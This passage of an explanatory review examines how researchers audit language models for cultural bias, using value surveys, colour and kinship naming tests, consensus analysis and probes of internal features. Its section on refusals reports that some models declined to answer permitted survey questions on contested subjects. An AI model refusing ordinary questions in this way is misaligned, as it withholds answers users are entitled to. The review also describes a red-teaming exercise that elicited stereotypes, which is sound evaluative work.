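The models' precise positions were unreliable. Changing only the tone of the introduction moved Mistral-7B by up to 2.41 units, about as far as GPT-4o was from the average country in the earlier study, but moved Qwen2.5-3B by at most 0.11. Asking about "the role of God" rather than God's importance also raised the median ratio for that question from 0.95 to 1.45.

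The ratio is a strict test. Nguyen and Ahmad note that adding the two kinds of noise gives an upper limit on the total. If the two are independent, the total is the square root of the sum of their squares, and GPT-4o's ratio on happiness becomes √(0.32² + 0.38²) / 0.59 = 0.84, which passes. The ratio also describes a single answer, while a position on the map averages many, so random errors partly cancel out, but averaging does not remove the effect of a change of tone that pushes every answer in the same direction.

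A more basic limit is that the "signal" is the difference between models, not between countries. If all 12 models gave almost exactly the average Swedish answer, the signal would be close to zero and the ratio could be very large, even though the models clearly resembled Sweden. A high ratio therefore shows that the question can't reliably distinguish one model from another. Researchers would have to compare the noise with the spread between countries to find out whether the question can distinguish a Swedish answer from a Jordanian one.

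Models' rankings seem to be more stable than their exact positions on the map. In *GYROval*, Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models scenarios with two defensible choices, one at each end of an axis of the map. Changes of role, topic, language and sampling settings moved the scores by more than 20% of the scale but largely preserved the models' order. A claim that one model leans further towards self-expression than another is therefore safer than a claim that either has Dutch values.

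### Refusals

Llama 3.1-8B gave no usable answer about homosexuality or abortion after any of the 30 introductions, and AceGPT gave none about national pride, so neither could be placed on the map. Nguyen and Ahmad blame safety training, which makes models avoid the contested subjects that best distinguish cultures. If so, these surveys will become less informative as developers train models to be more cautious.

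The explanation fits Llama, which answered almost everything else. It fits AceGPT less well, because happiness is hardly a contested subject, yet AceGPT gave a usable answer about it after only 6 of the 30 introductions. AceGPT may often have failed to reply in the required form.

### The training-data explanation

Tao and colleagues suggested three possible causes of the lean: skewed training text, prompts in English, and the values of American developers. Nguyen and Ahmad challenge the first. They argue that if training text were the cause, models made for other populations should be closer to those populations on the map. Yet the Chinese Qwen models were in the self-expression half. AceGPT, an Arabic model, had one missing answer, and when the researchers filled it in with a neutral value, the model was near countries in East Asia and eastern Europe but not near any Arab country. They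 conclude that the lean comes less from training data than from using a ten-question survey in English.

Their evidence for this is weak. They asked every question in English, which may bring out what a model learned from English text. Nine of the 12 models are small, with 8 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) or fewer, and small models may handle such questions poorly in any language. AceGPT is an existing model that was trained further on Arabic, so much of what it learned may have come from other text. Two of the Qwen models were also extremely secular, and East Asian countries are among the most secular on the map. A fairer test would compare the same model before and after training on a large amount of Arabic text, with questions in both English and Arabic.

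Post-training could also produce part of the Western lean. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini rated the justifiability of homosexuality 10 out of 10 every time. No country's average could be 10 unless everyone there gave that answer, so this looks more like training against prejudice than an imitation of Western opinion. The written principles used in training are another possible source. *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?* (Pourdavood, 2026) examines whether Anthropic's principles reflect their authors' cultural perspective.

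Studies of Chinese and American models disagree about how much a developer's country matters. *Cultural Representation Bias and Alignment Divergence in Large Language Models* (Kan, He and colleagues, 2026) found that Western models prioritized ideas such as autonomy, while Chinese models prioritized ideas such as harmony. But *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (Sukiennik, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that both Chinese and American models matched the United States better than they matched China. Sukiennik, Xu and colleagues told ten models to answer as an average person from each of 20 countries, so their study tested how well the models could adapt rather than their default assumptions.

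Sukiennik and colleagues also found that models can seem to match a country well without adapting to it. The models' answers for all countries were close together and near the middle of the scales. India's real scores are near the worldwide average, so the models seemed to match it well. The researchers therefore divided each country's distance from the worldwide average by the models' error for that country. A model that gave the worldwide average for every country would score 1. The United States scored 1.99, but 15 of the 20 countries, including China, France and Portugal, scored below 1, which means the worldwide average would have been closer to their real scores than the models' answers were.

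### Advice on personal dilemmas

Many people ask chatbots what to do about a family quarrel, but few ask them to rate abortion from 1 to 10. Jeripity Venkata (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash ten dilemmas in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* In one, a newly married woman's husband and both families expect her to give up her career.

For nine countries, each dilemma came in three versions: in the local language, in the local language with a sentence such as "I am from India", and in English with that sentence. For the United States, the audit used an English version that named no country. Two other models scored the 840 replies on a scale from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist), and the audit compared these scores with World Values Survey answers converted to the same scale.

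On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than the survey answers. Japan was the only country where the advice was more collectivist, which Jeripity Venkata attributes to an outdated stereotype of the Japanese. The table gives four countries' averages, calculated from the audit's published scores.

| Country | Survey answers | Models' advice | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 2.05 | 3.91 | +1.85 |
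| India | 2.22 | 3.04 | +0.82 |
| United States | 3.58 | 4.23 | +0.65 |
| Japan | 4.11 | 3.68 | −0.43 |

The gap for the United States is almost as large as the one for India. If the models were applying American values to everyone, their advice should have matched the American survey answers. Either the models are more individualist than Americans too, or the two scales aren't comparable.

The scales are suspect. China's survey score on authority is exactly 1.00 and Mexico's is 5.00. According to the audit, these are the ends of the answer scale, which would mean that everyone in China gave one extreme answer and everyone in Mexico gave the other. More probably, the conversion stretched the differences between countries to fill the scale. The survey questions also appear to be mislabelled. The audit uses question 45 for attitudes to divorce and question 71 for authority, but in the survey's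 seventh wave question 45 is about greater respect for authority and question 71 is about confidence in the government. The sizes of the gaps, including Japan's, are therefore unreliable.

The dilemmas invite individualist advice. The woman says she doesn't want to give up her career, and a student whose parents chose his degree says he hates it deeply. A sympathetic friend in Lagos might side with them too, whatever most Nigerians tell an interviewer about family duty. A better comparison would be with the advice that people in each country give on the same ten dilemmas.

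Scores for the models' advice did differ by country, from 4.23 for the English version with no country to 3.04 for Indian users. But the two models that scored the replies had access to each user's country, which may have biased the scores. Their scores correlated only moderately (0.58), and no human rater checked them.

### Asking in another language

The audit's cleanest comparison is between languages, because the dilemmas and countries stay the same. When the prompt named the country, switching from English to the local language made Claude's advice slightly more collectivist (by 0.14 points) and Gemini's slightly more individualist (also by 0.14). GPT-5.4's advice did not change significantly. So prompting in the local language doesn't reliably make a model's advice reflect local values.

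An earlier study, *Cultural tendencies in generative AI*, suggested a clearer pattern. Lu, Song and Zhang (2025) gave GPT a range of psychological tests in Chinese and English. Its answers were more holistic and put more weight on relationships with others in Chinese, and were more independent and analytic in English. MIT Sloan, where the study's lead author works, reports the same shift for ERNIE, a model from the Chinese company Baidu.

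In *The fragility of “cultural tendencies” in LLMs*, Sun and Wang (2025) tried to repeat this with eight models. They used 30 to 60 questions in each of four main experiments, whereas some of the original tests had as few as four. They found no overall effect of language. A few models changed on particular tests, but none did so consistently.

This counts against a general rule that models answer holistically in Chinese, but it doesn't show that the original result was a fluke. Sun and Wang had to write new questions because the original ones weren't public, and they asked the models to justify each answer, which could change the answer. In one experiment, they told the models to answer as "an average Chinese person" in both languages, which could easily hide any effect of the language itself.

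Other results are also mixed. *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms* (2026) reports that models described landscapes with more objects in Chinese (10.7 on average) than in English (8.9), as research on East Asian perception would predict, but Chinese prompts did not produce the expected style of thinking overall. In *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses*, models judged the same account of depression more severe, and recommended a therapist more often, in English than in Chinese. Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, compared models with the World Values Survey in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese, and warn that skill in a language doesn't guarantee a good match with its speakers' values.

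The largest study uses real conversations instead of test questions. Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages*, published in July 2026, covers 309,815 conversations in 20 languages, divided about equally among the languages and three versions of Claude. It proceeded in three steps:

1. The researchers grouped 3,307 values from an earlier study of Claude's replies, such as "encouragement" and "accuracy", into 339 broader ones.
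2. Claude marked which of these values its replies expressed in each conversation.
3. A statistical method found which values tended to occur together and arranged them along four axes, such as warmth versus rigour.

Claude's replies expressed the most warmth in Hindi and Arabic and the most rigour in English and Russian, even after the researchers controlled for the task, the topic and the values that users expressed. Someone who asks in Hindi for feedback on a business plan may therefore end up thinking better of the plan than someone who asks in Russian.

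Russian is at the same end as English, so this isn't a division between the West and the rest. The four axes account for only 15% of the variation in the values expressed. Anthropic doesn't know what causes the differences or how many of them users would want. Some may come from the labelling, because Claude could be counting the ordinary politeness of Hindi as extra warmth. Hindi speakers could check this by rating a sample of the replies.

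### When the same question measures different things

All these comparisons assume *measurement invariance*, the condition that a question measures the same thing in the same way in every group. Psychologists express it with a simple model of an answer:

x = intercept + loading × trait + error

Here x is the answer and the trait is what the question is meant to measure. The *intercept* is the answer expected from someone whose trait is zero, and the *loading* is how much the answer rises for each unit of the trait. The error is everything else that affects the answer, and it averages out over many people.

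Suppose a survey measures self-expression by asking how willing people are to sign a petition, from 0 to 10. In these invented examples, the trait is equally strong in all three countries:

| Country | Intercept | Loading | Trait | Average answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, where petitions are common | 2 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| B, where few people ever see a petition | 0 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| C, where signing can cost people their jobs | 2 | 0.25 | 4 | 3 |

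Anyone who compared the averages would conclude that people in country A value self-expression most. The comparison is fair only if each question has the same intercept and loading in every country. Researchers can test for this when several questions measure the same trait, because answers to a question with a different intercept or loading in one country won't fit the pattern of answers to the other questions there.

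The map's values may fail a less demanding test. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) cites a warning by Alemán and Woods (2016) that, outside advanced post-industrial democracies, the survey's value scales lack both *configural* invariance, meaning that the same questions group together to form a trait, and *metric* invariance, meaning that the questions have the same loadings. *Measuring the Machine*, by contrast, describes the survey's questions as extensively checked and comparable across societies. But the scales built from those questions may not work well even if the individual questions do.

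Placing a model on a value survey treats it as another group of respondents, but several questions can't mean the same to a model as to a person. For example, the survey covers national pride and signing petitions, and a model has no nationality and has never signed a petition. Its answers can also depend on how the options are labelled. Didenko and colleagues cite research in which 43 models favoured the option labelled "A", even when the options were in random order.

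A preference for the letter A would move a model towards the Western end of the map's self-expression axis even if its values didn't lean that way. In Nguyen and Ahmad's wording, option A is "most people can be trusted" on one question and having signed a petition on another, and both answers count towards self-expression. The noise-to-signal ratio couldn't detect this because the questions were worded the same way after all 30 introductions. Swapping the options in half of the trials would remove most of the effect.

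### The axes as an imposed etic

A survey can also miss distinctions that matter outside the culture of its designers. Principal component analysis only finds patterns in answers to the questions the survey asks. The map measures religion partly by the importance of God, so a devout Buddhist who makes daily offerings but doesn't believe in a creator could count as secular. The survey's question about children offers 11 qualities, including independence, imagination and obedience, but not respect for ancestors. If a community's most important moral distinction concerns duties to the dead, the map can't show it, and a model that had never learned the distinction would score just as well.

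The map is then an imposed etic, and an audit that relies on it repeats the bias it is meant to detect. Scoring advice as individualist or collectivist carries the same risk, because a reply that tells a daughter to keep her job so that she can support her parents fits both labels. Using a national average also assumes that people in a country share one set of answers, an assumption that cultural consensus analysis can check.

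The World Values Survey does well for people by Harris's standard of predictive success. Atari and colleagues cite evidence that its answers predict cooperative behaviour, corruption and electoral fraud. The evidence is much weaker for models. Didenko and colleagues cite one study in which models' answers to a values questionnaire had almost no correlation (a median of 0.04) with their responses, in their own words, to described situations. In another, models' expressed values had a correlation below 0.3 with their behaviour in a donation task.

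## Tests that do not supply the categories in advance

A value survey can only find distinctions that its questions cover. Anthropologists and psychologists also have methods in which participants name things, sort them or choose the examples themselves, and the researcher works out the categories from what they did. Most of these methods can be used on models too.

An auditor first has to know whether a category differs between cultures. If people everywhere separate red from green, a model that separates them has no cultural bias on that point, whatever texts it learned from. This is hard to settle even for colour, on which researchers have more comparable data than on almost any other subject.

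### Are colour categories universal?

For *Basic Color Terms* (1969), Brent Berlin and Paul Kay asked speakers of 20 languages to name colour chips and point out the best example of each colour. They proposed that languages draw on eleven basic categories and add them in a partly fixed order. In their account, every language has words for dark and light, the third word added is for red, and the fourth is for yellow or green.

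Critics objected that most of the speakers lived around San Francisco and also knew English. The World Color Survey later collected names for 330 colour chips in 110 languages of non-industrialised societies. Across these languages, the best examples of colour terms cluster near the colours that English speakers call white, black, red, green, yellow and blue.

Debi Roberson, Ian Davies and Jules Davidoff (2000) replied with evidence from the Berinmo of Papua New Guinea, whose language doesn't separate blue from green but has a boundary between *nol* and *wor* among the yellowish greens. Participants saw three colours and said which two looked most alike. English speakers tended to pair colours from the same side of the blue–green boundary, and the Berinmo paired colours from the same side of theirs. Participants may have silently named the colours to help them choose, so the result doesn't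 prove that the two groups saw the colours differently.

These findings are compatible, because languages can share the centres of their colour categories and still draw the boundaries differently. In *Colour in Translation*, Mylonas, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) describe the current consensus as being that both perception and language shape colour categories. They add that Berlin and Kay's criteria for a "basic" term, such as being a single word that isn't the name of an object, relied on expert judgement and don't suit all languages equally well.

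An auditor should therefore test the centres of colour categories separately from their boundaries. A model may be right to give much the same best example of red in every language, but if it marks a blue–green boundary in Berinmo, it has imported that boundary from another language.

### Free naming by people and models

In *free naming*, participants see one item at a time and say what they would call it. Mylonas and colleagues did this with 600 colours and speakers of American English, British English, French, Greek and Himba, the language of the Namibian people who also took part in the free sorting of faces. They calculated that covering the whole range of colours takes 47 names in American English, 32 in British English, 32 in Greek, 27 in French and 7 in Himba. The Himba word *burou* covers nine American terms, from "navy blue" to "turquoise".

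The gap between Himba and the European languages is much larger than the uncertainty in these figures. Four algorithms gave counts of 6 or 7 for Himba and 32 to 47 for American English. The apparent difference between American and British English may therefore come from the choice of algorithm.

The researchers next asked Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, to translate colour names and give the screen colour that best showed each one. It mostly gave the same colour whatever the language. It gave the pure blue of a computer screen for "blue", French *bleu* and Greek *ble*, even though *ble* means only dark blue. The researchers measured how far its choices were from people's best examples on a scale where 1 is a barely noticeable difference and 10 is a very large one. The average distance was 28.1 for Himba, 18.6 for Greek, and 16.9 for both French and American English.

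Mylonas and colleagues call the model's colours Western-centric, but the model was about as far from American speakers as from French ones, so it wasn't simply applying American categories to everyone. A model could easily pick up pure screen blue, a computing convention, from web pages and code. Some of the distance may also come from the method, because the study's best examples for American English were on average 12.1 away from those in an earlier thesaurus of English colour names.

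In *Color Names in Vision-Language Models*, Gomez-Villa, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues (2025) showed several small models 957 plain coloured squares, asked them to name each colour in their own words, and repeated every question 100 times. In English, all the models shared 21 terms, which made up about two-thirds of their answers. They shared 22 terms in Chinese and 13 in Spanish, but only 6 or 7 in French, Italian and Portuguese.

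The researchers attribute this to unequal training data. If so, the imbalance favours English and Chinese speakers and disadvantages French and Korean speakers. However, as the researchers acknowledge, a term counts as shared only if every model uses it, so one model with poor French is enough to shrink the French set. Counting each model's terms separately would show how much of the gap this effect explains.

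### How a list can return

Free naming can bring back a fixed list at two points, and the first is the instructions. When Gomez-Villa and colleagues repeated Berlin and Kay's color-naming experiment on models, they asked for the most basic term, in one word, without compounds or modifiers such as "light". The models matched human naming on 83% to 100% of the 111 color chips that people name most consistently. On all 330 chips, they matched two computer models of human naming only 64% to 83% of the time. At least one of those computer models uses just the eleven basic categories, so "teal" would presumably count as a mistake, although many people would say it.

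The second point is how researchers code the answers. In *Not All Color Categories Are Equally Stable* (Toganas, Yerkin and colleagues, 2026), 92 people at a university in Kazakhstan named 18 shades of red, yellow and green in Kazakh, Russian or English. The researchers then assigned every answer to a category from a dictionary they had drawn up. They report that 66% of the answers to green shades were "green", compared with 46% for red and 39% for yellow, and conclude that green is the broadest category.

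Their dictionary counts "olive green" and "lime green" as green but puts "olive" and "lime" in separate categories of their own. If lime and *salatovy*, a Russian word for lettuce green, counted as green, the figure would rise from 66% to 83%. The dictionary also lists *külgin*, an ordinary Kazakh word for purple, as "unknown". Only 56 of the 975 answers were in Kazakh, so this error hardly affects the totals, but it would matter a great deal in a study of Kazakh colour categories. Publishing the raw answers and having native speakers code them independently would expose such problems.

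### Colour categories that emerge by themselves

If a model's colour categories resemble English ones, the model may have copied them from English text, or it may have arrived at them for the same reasons people did. Imel and Zaslavsky tried to distinguish between these explanations in *Evolution and compression in LLMs* (2025).

They start from a theory that languages balance two demands. Fewer words make a vocabulary simpler, but more words let a listener work out more exactly which colour the speaker means. A language with one word for all 330 chips would convey nothing. One with a separate word for each chip would need about 8.4 bits per colour (log₂ 330) if all chips came up equally often. The theory gives each vocabulary a cost:

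cost = complexity − β × accuracy

Complexity is the information that words carry about the speaker's meaning, accuracy is the information they carry about the actual colour, and β sets the weight given to accuracy. Human languages come close to the best possible trade-off between the two, each for its own value of β. This would explain why languages differ and why their differences aren't arbitrary.

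The researchers first had 39 models name the colour chips from a fixed list of English terms. Larger models with post-training named them most like English speakers, though many well-known models did poorly. Some, including one version of the open model Olmo 2, grouped the chips more like speakers of languages with very little written text than like English speakers. The models are very unlikely to have copied those languages. But a model that uses few of the available words will produce groupings like those of a language with few colour terms, even if the cause is only that it is bad at the task.

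The second experiment used no real words:

1. The researchers assigned made-up words to the 330 chips at random.
2. They gave a model a sample of chips with their words. The chips appeared as sets of numbers described only as "features", with no mention of colour.
3. The model assigned a word to every chip.
4. A sample of its answers became the examples for the next round, as when one generation learns a language from the last.

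Over the rounds, the random vocabularies became more orderly, more efficient, and more like those in the World Color Survey. An earlier experiment with people had the same outcome. Gemini 2.0 produced vocabularies as varied in complexity as human ones, while three other models ended up producing simple ones.

A resemblance to English is therefore weak evidence that a model has taken over a specifically English category. But the models may have had help from their training. Web pages often list English colour names next to the same kind of numbers the models were given, so a model could have recognised the colours. In the naming task, the models did much worse when the researchers switched to a numerical system closer to human perception. The researchers also fixed the number of made-up words, so the number of categories didn't emerge freely.

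### Kinship terms

Kinship terms vary more plainly between cultures. They can depend on sex, age, generation, marriage and the side of the family, but according to *If you can distinguish, you can express* (2025), no system uses more than a fraction of the possible distinctions. English is therefore not unusual in using one word for several kinds of relative. Tamil uses the same word for both grandfathers, while Hindi and Korean have different words for the mother's father and the father's father.

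Pardasani and Singh (2026), in *Recognized but Not Produced*, tested whether five open models make the distinctions between relatives that Hindi, Tamil and Korean require. In Hindi, for example, a father's elder brother is *tau* and his younger brother is *chacha*. The models had to write a birthday greeting or a wedding invitation to a relative whom the prompt described exactly in English. An answer counted as correct if it contained an accepted term in the right script.

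The best model, GLM-5.1 from China, used a correct term 72% of the time. Sarvam-M, from an Indian company, managed 40% and Llama 3.3 only 24%. When the researchers offered four terms to choose from, the results were much better:

| Model | Chose the right term from four | Used it in a message |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 91% | 36% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78% | 24% |

A multiple-choice audit would thus have missed most of the problem, because the listed options prompt a distinction that the model doesn't make on its own. The wrong options were also easy to rule out, since the researchers didn't pick ones similar to the right answer. Part of the gap has nothing to do with kinship, because Llama wrote all its Korean messages in the Latin alphabet and every one counted as wrong, although it had chosen the right Korean term every time. Without Korean, its scores would be 66% and 37%, and the gap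 would shrink from 54 points to 29.

The models' mistakes in Hindi don't seem to come from English categories either. The models were right 43 percentage points more often for relatives on the father's side than for the matching relatives on the mother's side, and GPT-OSS used the word for a father's mother when the prompt described a mother's mother. English uses the same words for both sides, so its categories wouldn't explain this difference. The models may default to whichever Hindi word is more common in their data. In Korean the average difference was 4 points. In Tamil it was 9, even though four of the five pairs share a word, which shows how large a difference can arise by chance.

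### Sorting and odd-one-out choices

Names don't always reveal how people group things. An English speaker may call her father's brothers and her mother's brothers "uncle" even if her relationships with the two groups are very different. In *free sorting*, participants put items into as many piles as they like and then explain the piles. To test a model, the researcher asks it to group a list of items and repeats this many times, shuffling the list each time because the order can affect the answer.

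In an *odd-one-out* test, participants see three items and choose the one that doesn't belong. This amounts to choosing the two that are most alike, as in the triads that Atari and colleagues gave to a model. Choices across many sets of three show how similar each pair seems to the participants. The task is easy to explain in any language, but even ten items make 120 sets, and participants have to choose even when all three items seem equally different.

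Suppose a researcher wants to compare how English and Mandarin group ten relatives, two of each kind in this table. The last column adds a third grouping, by side of the family.

| Relatives (two of each) | English | Mandarin | Side of the family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Father's elder brothers | uncle | *bófù* | father's |
| Father's younger brothers | uncle | *shūshu* | father's |
| Mother's brothers | uncle | *jiùjiu* | mother's |
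| Father's sisters | aunt | *gūgu* | father's |
| Mother's sisters | aunt | *yímā* | mother's |

The *adjusted Rand index* measures how well two groupings agree. It looks at every pair of items and asks whether each grouping puts them together:

index = (S − E) / (M − E)

S is the number of pairs that both groupings put together. If one grouping puts A pairs together, the other puts B together, and there are N pairs in all, then E = A × B / N is the value of S expected by chance, and M = (A + B) / 2 is the maximum value of S used in this formula. The index is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for groupings that agree no more than expected by chance.

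Ten relatives make N = 45 pairs. English groups them as six uncles and four aunts, which gives A = 15 + 6 = 21. Mandarin splits them into five groups of two, so B = 5. English also keeps each of those five pairs together, so S = 5. Then E = 21 × 5 / 45 = 2.33 and M = (21 + 5) / 2 = 13, and the index is (5 − 2.33) / (13 − 2.33) = 0.25. A simpler measure, the share of pairs that the two groupings treat alike, gives 29 out of 45, or 64%, but much of that agreement is due to chance.

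Suppose a model, asked in Mandarin to sort the same relatives, follows the Mandarin terms except that it groups all four of the father's brothers together. It ignores whether each brother is older or younger than the father, but still separates the father's side of the family from the mother's. Its index is 0.67 with Mandarin and 0.44 with English.

A model whose groups match Mandarin poorly doesn't necessarily use English ones, so the researcher has to compare its groups with both. For example, sorting by side of the family gives groups of six and four, as English does, and the index with Mandarin is again 0.25. But the index with English is −0.07, slightly worse than chance. The result also depends on which relatives are in the set. Leaving out the father's elder brothers would remove the distinction of age. *On the Optimality of Kinship Naming* (2025) uses a fuller set, a family tree of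 33 relatives, to compare human terms with those that neural networks invent while communicating with each other.

A real study would also need people to do the sorting, because Mandarin speakers might ignore their kin terms and sort relatives by how often they see them. The level of agreement between two random halves of the Mandarin speakers would be a realistic target for the model, since the halves won't match perfectly either.

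Researchers can also compute clusters directly from a model's representations of words, without prompting it. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025) found that such clusters lost less detail than human categories for the same degree of simplification. People may accept this loss because their categories are more flexible in use. A mismatch between a model's clusters and one culture's categories could therefore reflect a general difference between models and people, so detecting a cultural slant requires comparing the clusters with the categories of several cultures.

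### Whether people share one set of answers

All these comparisons need a human standard, and averaging people's answers assumes that those people share one. *Cultural consensus analysis*, which Romney, Weller and Batchelder introduced in 1986, tests this assumption. It treats a survey like an exam without an answer key and tries to infer the key from people's answers.

In the basic model, each person knows the culture's answer to some share of the questions, called the person's *competence*, and guesses the rest. If there is a single answer key, the agreement between two people, corrected for guessing, should equal the product of their competences. For example, two people with competences of 0.8 and 0.5 should have a corrected agreement of 0.4. If so, one number per person should account for the agreement between every pair.

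To check this, the researcher puts the agreements in a square table, with a row and a column for each person, and calculates its *eigenvalues*. The first eigenvalue measures how much of the pattern one set of scores can explain, and the second does the same for a further, independent set. By a common rule of thumb, people share one answer key if the first is at least three times the second. The table below shows three invented groups of ten people, in which agreement is 0.6 within a camp and zero between camps.

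| Group | First eigenvalue | Second eigenvalue | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One camp of ten | 6.4 | 0.4 | 16 |
| Two camps of five | 3.4 | 3.4 | 1 |
| Camps of eight and two | 5.2 | 1.6 | 3.25 |

The last group passes the test even though a fifth of its members have their own answer key. The method would give those two people a competence of zero, as if they knew nothing about their culture. The researcher should therefore check who has the low scores as well as the ratio.

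Pothugunta and Lalor applied the method to language models in *Carefully Considering Culture* (August 2026). They had ten models answer World Values Survey questions on 12 subjects as people from each of ten countries would. Each model was given six versions of each prompt, which made 60 artificial respondents per country. For each country, they recovered one answer key from the models and another from the real respondents, and checked how many answers matched. They also compared how much the members of each group agreed, measured by the first eigenvalue's share of the total.

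On corruption, the models' answer key matched people's on 80% or more of the questions, and on religion the match was at least as good. On both topics, the models' answers agreed with one another more than people's did. The same was true on science and technology, but there the models' key matched people's on only 36% of the questions in the five more ethnically diverse countries and 48% in the five less diverse ones. On happiness, the models' answers agreed with one another less than people's did, especially for the less diverse countries. A model can therefore get the typical answer right but misrepresent how widely people hold it.

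The study's design explains part of the models' agreement. The method assumes that respondents answer independently, but each model appears six times, and five of the ten models belong to the Qwen family. Sixty answers from closely related sources would agree more than answers from 60 strangers, even if the models had no special tendency towards uniformity. Using one version of each unrelated model would be a fairer test, though ten respondents are very few.

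Consensus analysis recovers the answers from the data, but researchers still have to write the questions. Anthropologists often first ask people to list everything they can think of on a subject, such as kinds of illness, and then build the questions from those lists. The study of language models skipped this step and used an existing survey.

### Concepts chosen by native speakers

A set of test pictures can start from people's own lists in the same way. Liu, Bugliarello and colleagues (2021), in *Visually Grounded Reasoning across Languages and Cultures*, built one called MaRVL, for speakers of Indonesian, Swahili, Tamil, Turkish and Mandarin Chinese:

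1. The researchers took 18 broad subjects, such as musical instruments, from a dictionary project that covers languages around the world.
2. For each language, five native speakers named five to ten concrete things per subject that were common in their culture, usually by linking to a Wikipedia page.
3. The researchers kept up to five of the most popular answers per subject, or more if there was a tie, as long as at least two people had given them. This left 86 to 96 concepts per language.
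4. Native speakers found photographs of each concept that looked typical to them.
5. Other native speakers wrote statements that were true of some pairs of photographs and false of others.

About 21% of the final concepts, such as the South Indian pancake *dosa* and Turkish oil wrestling, were missing from WordNet, so they could not have become ImageNet categories. The share was 30% for Tamil and 8% for Swahili.

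Liu and colleagues also looked at ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Most had a Wikipedia page in 30 or fewer languages. The classes were often too specific even for English speakers. Across 447 ImageNet concepts, the class was on average 1.7 levels further down WordNet's tree than the word people used for the object in the picture. English speakers called a *koto*, a Japanese stringed instrument, an "instrument", though Japanese speakers would probably be more precise.

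The Wikipedia count is a rough measure. A page on one breed of spaniel may exist in few languages because the subject is narrow, not because it is Western. MaRVL's concepts appeared in more languages than ImageNet's, but its annotators had mostly chosen them by finding a Wikipedia page, which favours well-covered subjects. Many of the workers hired through one of the project's two recruitment sites lived in North America or western Europe, so they may have chosen different concepts from people in Chennai or Dar es Salaam.

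Models did badly at first. They had to say whether each statement was true, so guessing would be right half the time. Models that scored about 73% on a similar English test averaged 54% to 56% on MaRVL, and 62% to 65% when software translated the statements into English. People scored 96%. When people carefully translated the Chinese statements into English, accuracy was still about 10 points below the English test, which the researchers attribute to the unfamiliar concepts and pictures. Translating English test items into Chinese lowered accuracy by 16 points, so language was the bigger obstacle.

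Later models largely closed the gap between languages. In *Pangea* (2024), Yue and colleagues report that GPT-4o scored a little over 80% both in English and on average across MaRVL's languages. This shows that the model can judge statements about things that Tamil speakers consider ordinary, but not how it would group or name those things unprompted. To find out, researchers could give a current model the photographs without the statements, ask what is in them, and compare its words with the annotators'.

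### Open-ended searches for bias

Local experts can also look for biases by talking with a model, without a fixed set of questions. In late 2024, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority and Humane Intelligence, an American non-profit, brought together 54 specialists from nine Asian countries, in fields such as linguistics and sociology, for a *red-teaming* exercise, in which people deliberately try to make a system fail. The participants questioned four models in English and in their own languages, and reported answers that contained cultural stereotypes.

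Someone who grew up in a society can recognise a slur or an assumption about caste that no outsider would think to include in a test. Most of the successful attempts were in the participants' own languages, not English. Counts from such an exercise depend on what people chose to try and for how long, so they don't measure how often ordinary users would meet the same problem. The organisers grouped the findings under broad headings, such as gender and ethnicity, so a local distinction can be lost in a heading, as *külgin* was lost in "unknown".

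Automated searches are cheaper. *OpenBias* (D'Incà, Peruzzo and colleagues, 2024) describes one for image generators:

1. A language model reads a large set of captions and proposes possible biases for each. For every one, it supplies a question and a list of possible answers.
2. The image generator draws pictures from the same captions.
3. A vision model answers the questions about the pictures, and the software calculates how unevenly the answers are spread.

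The score is 0 if all the listed answers are equally common and 1 if every picture gets the same answer. The method can find biases that people hadn't thought of measuring, such as a preference for one brand of laptop. The same group's *GradBias* (2024) estimates which words in a prompt contribute most to a bias.

The weakness is in the first step, because the language model that proposes the biases may have learned from much the same text as the image generator. Suppose that for the caption "a kitchen", the language model produces a question about style with two possible answers, modern and rustic. If 90% of the pictures are modern and 10% rustic, the bias score is 0.53. If the list had included a third answer, a separate wet kitchen, and no picture showed one, the score would be 0.70, so leaving that answer out makes the generator look fairer. If the language model never produces a question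 about whether a home has one kitchen or two, the search can't detect that the generator always draws one.

Researchers can measure how many distinctions a language model misses by having residents list their own before seeing the model's. If people in Malaysia name 40 distinctions between kitchens and the model lists only ten of them, it has missed three-quarters, however many others it adds. The residents' list will also have gaps, because people seldom mention what they take for granted. For example, a visitor from Ohio might be the first to mention that a home has a second kitchen.

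## Looking for cultural categories inside the network

The tests described so far judge a model only by its answers, and a wrong answer can have two causes. Suppose a model advises a host in Indonesia to unwrap a present in front of the guest. It may never have learned that Indonesians usually open presents later, or it may have learned the custom and failed to use it. More Indonesian data would help with the first problem, while the second needs a better prompt or a change in training. Researchers often can't tell which problem a model has from its answers alone, but if they have access to its activations, they can look for the knowledge directly.

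A language model computes a long list of activations for every word or piece of a word at each of its few dozen layers. This list is called the model's *state* at that point. To find out what a state contains, researchers can train a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads some property from it, such as the country a sentence is about. They can also use a *sparse autoencoder*, which rewrites the state as the sum of a few *features* from a dictionary of many thousands. Each feature is supposed to respond to only one thing, unlike a single unit of the network, which often responds to several unrelated things.

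A successful probe shows only that the model's internal state contains the information. To show that the model uses it, researchers have to *intervene*, which means changing that state while the model runs and checking whether the answer changes.

### Prototypes of 22 countries

Khanuja, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation*, combined all these tools in one audit:

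1. They sampled 100 statements about each of 22 countries from CANDLE, an existing collection of sentences about cultures. GPT-4.1 wrote about as many again on less familiar customs, without naming the country. After another model had checked the new statements, there were 4,334 in total.
2. They removed the country names from the statements and trained probes to identify the country from the model's state.
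3. They ran the statements through the model and recorded the highest activation of every feature in each one.
4. They calculated how much each feature reveals about the country and kept the most informative features.
5. They averaged these features over each country's statements to get a *prototype* of the country, then subtracted the average of all the prototypes.
6. They gave the model prompts that named no country and compared the features in each answer with each prototype.

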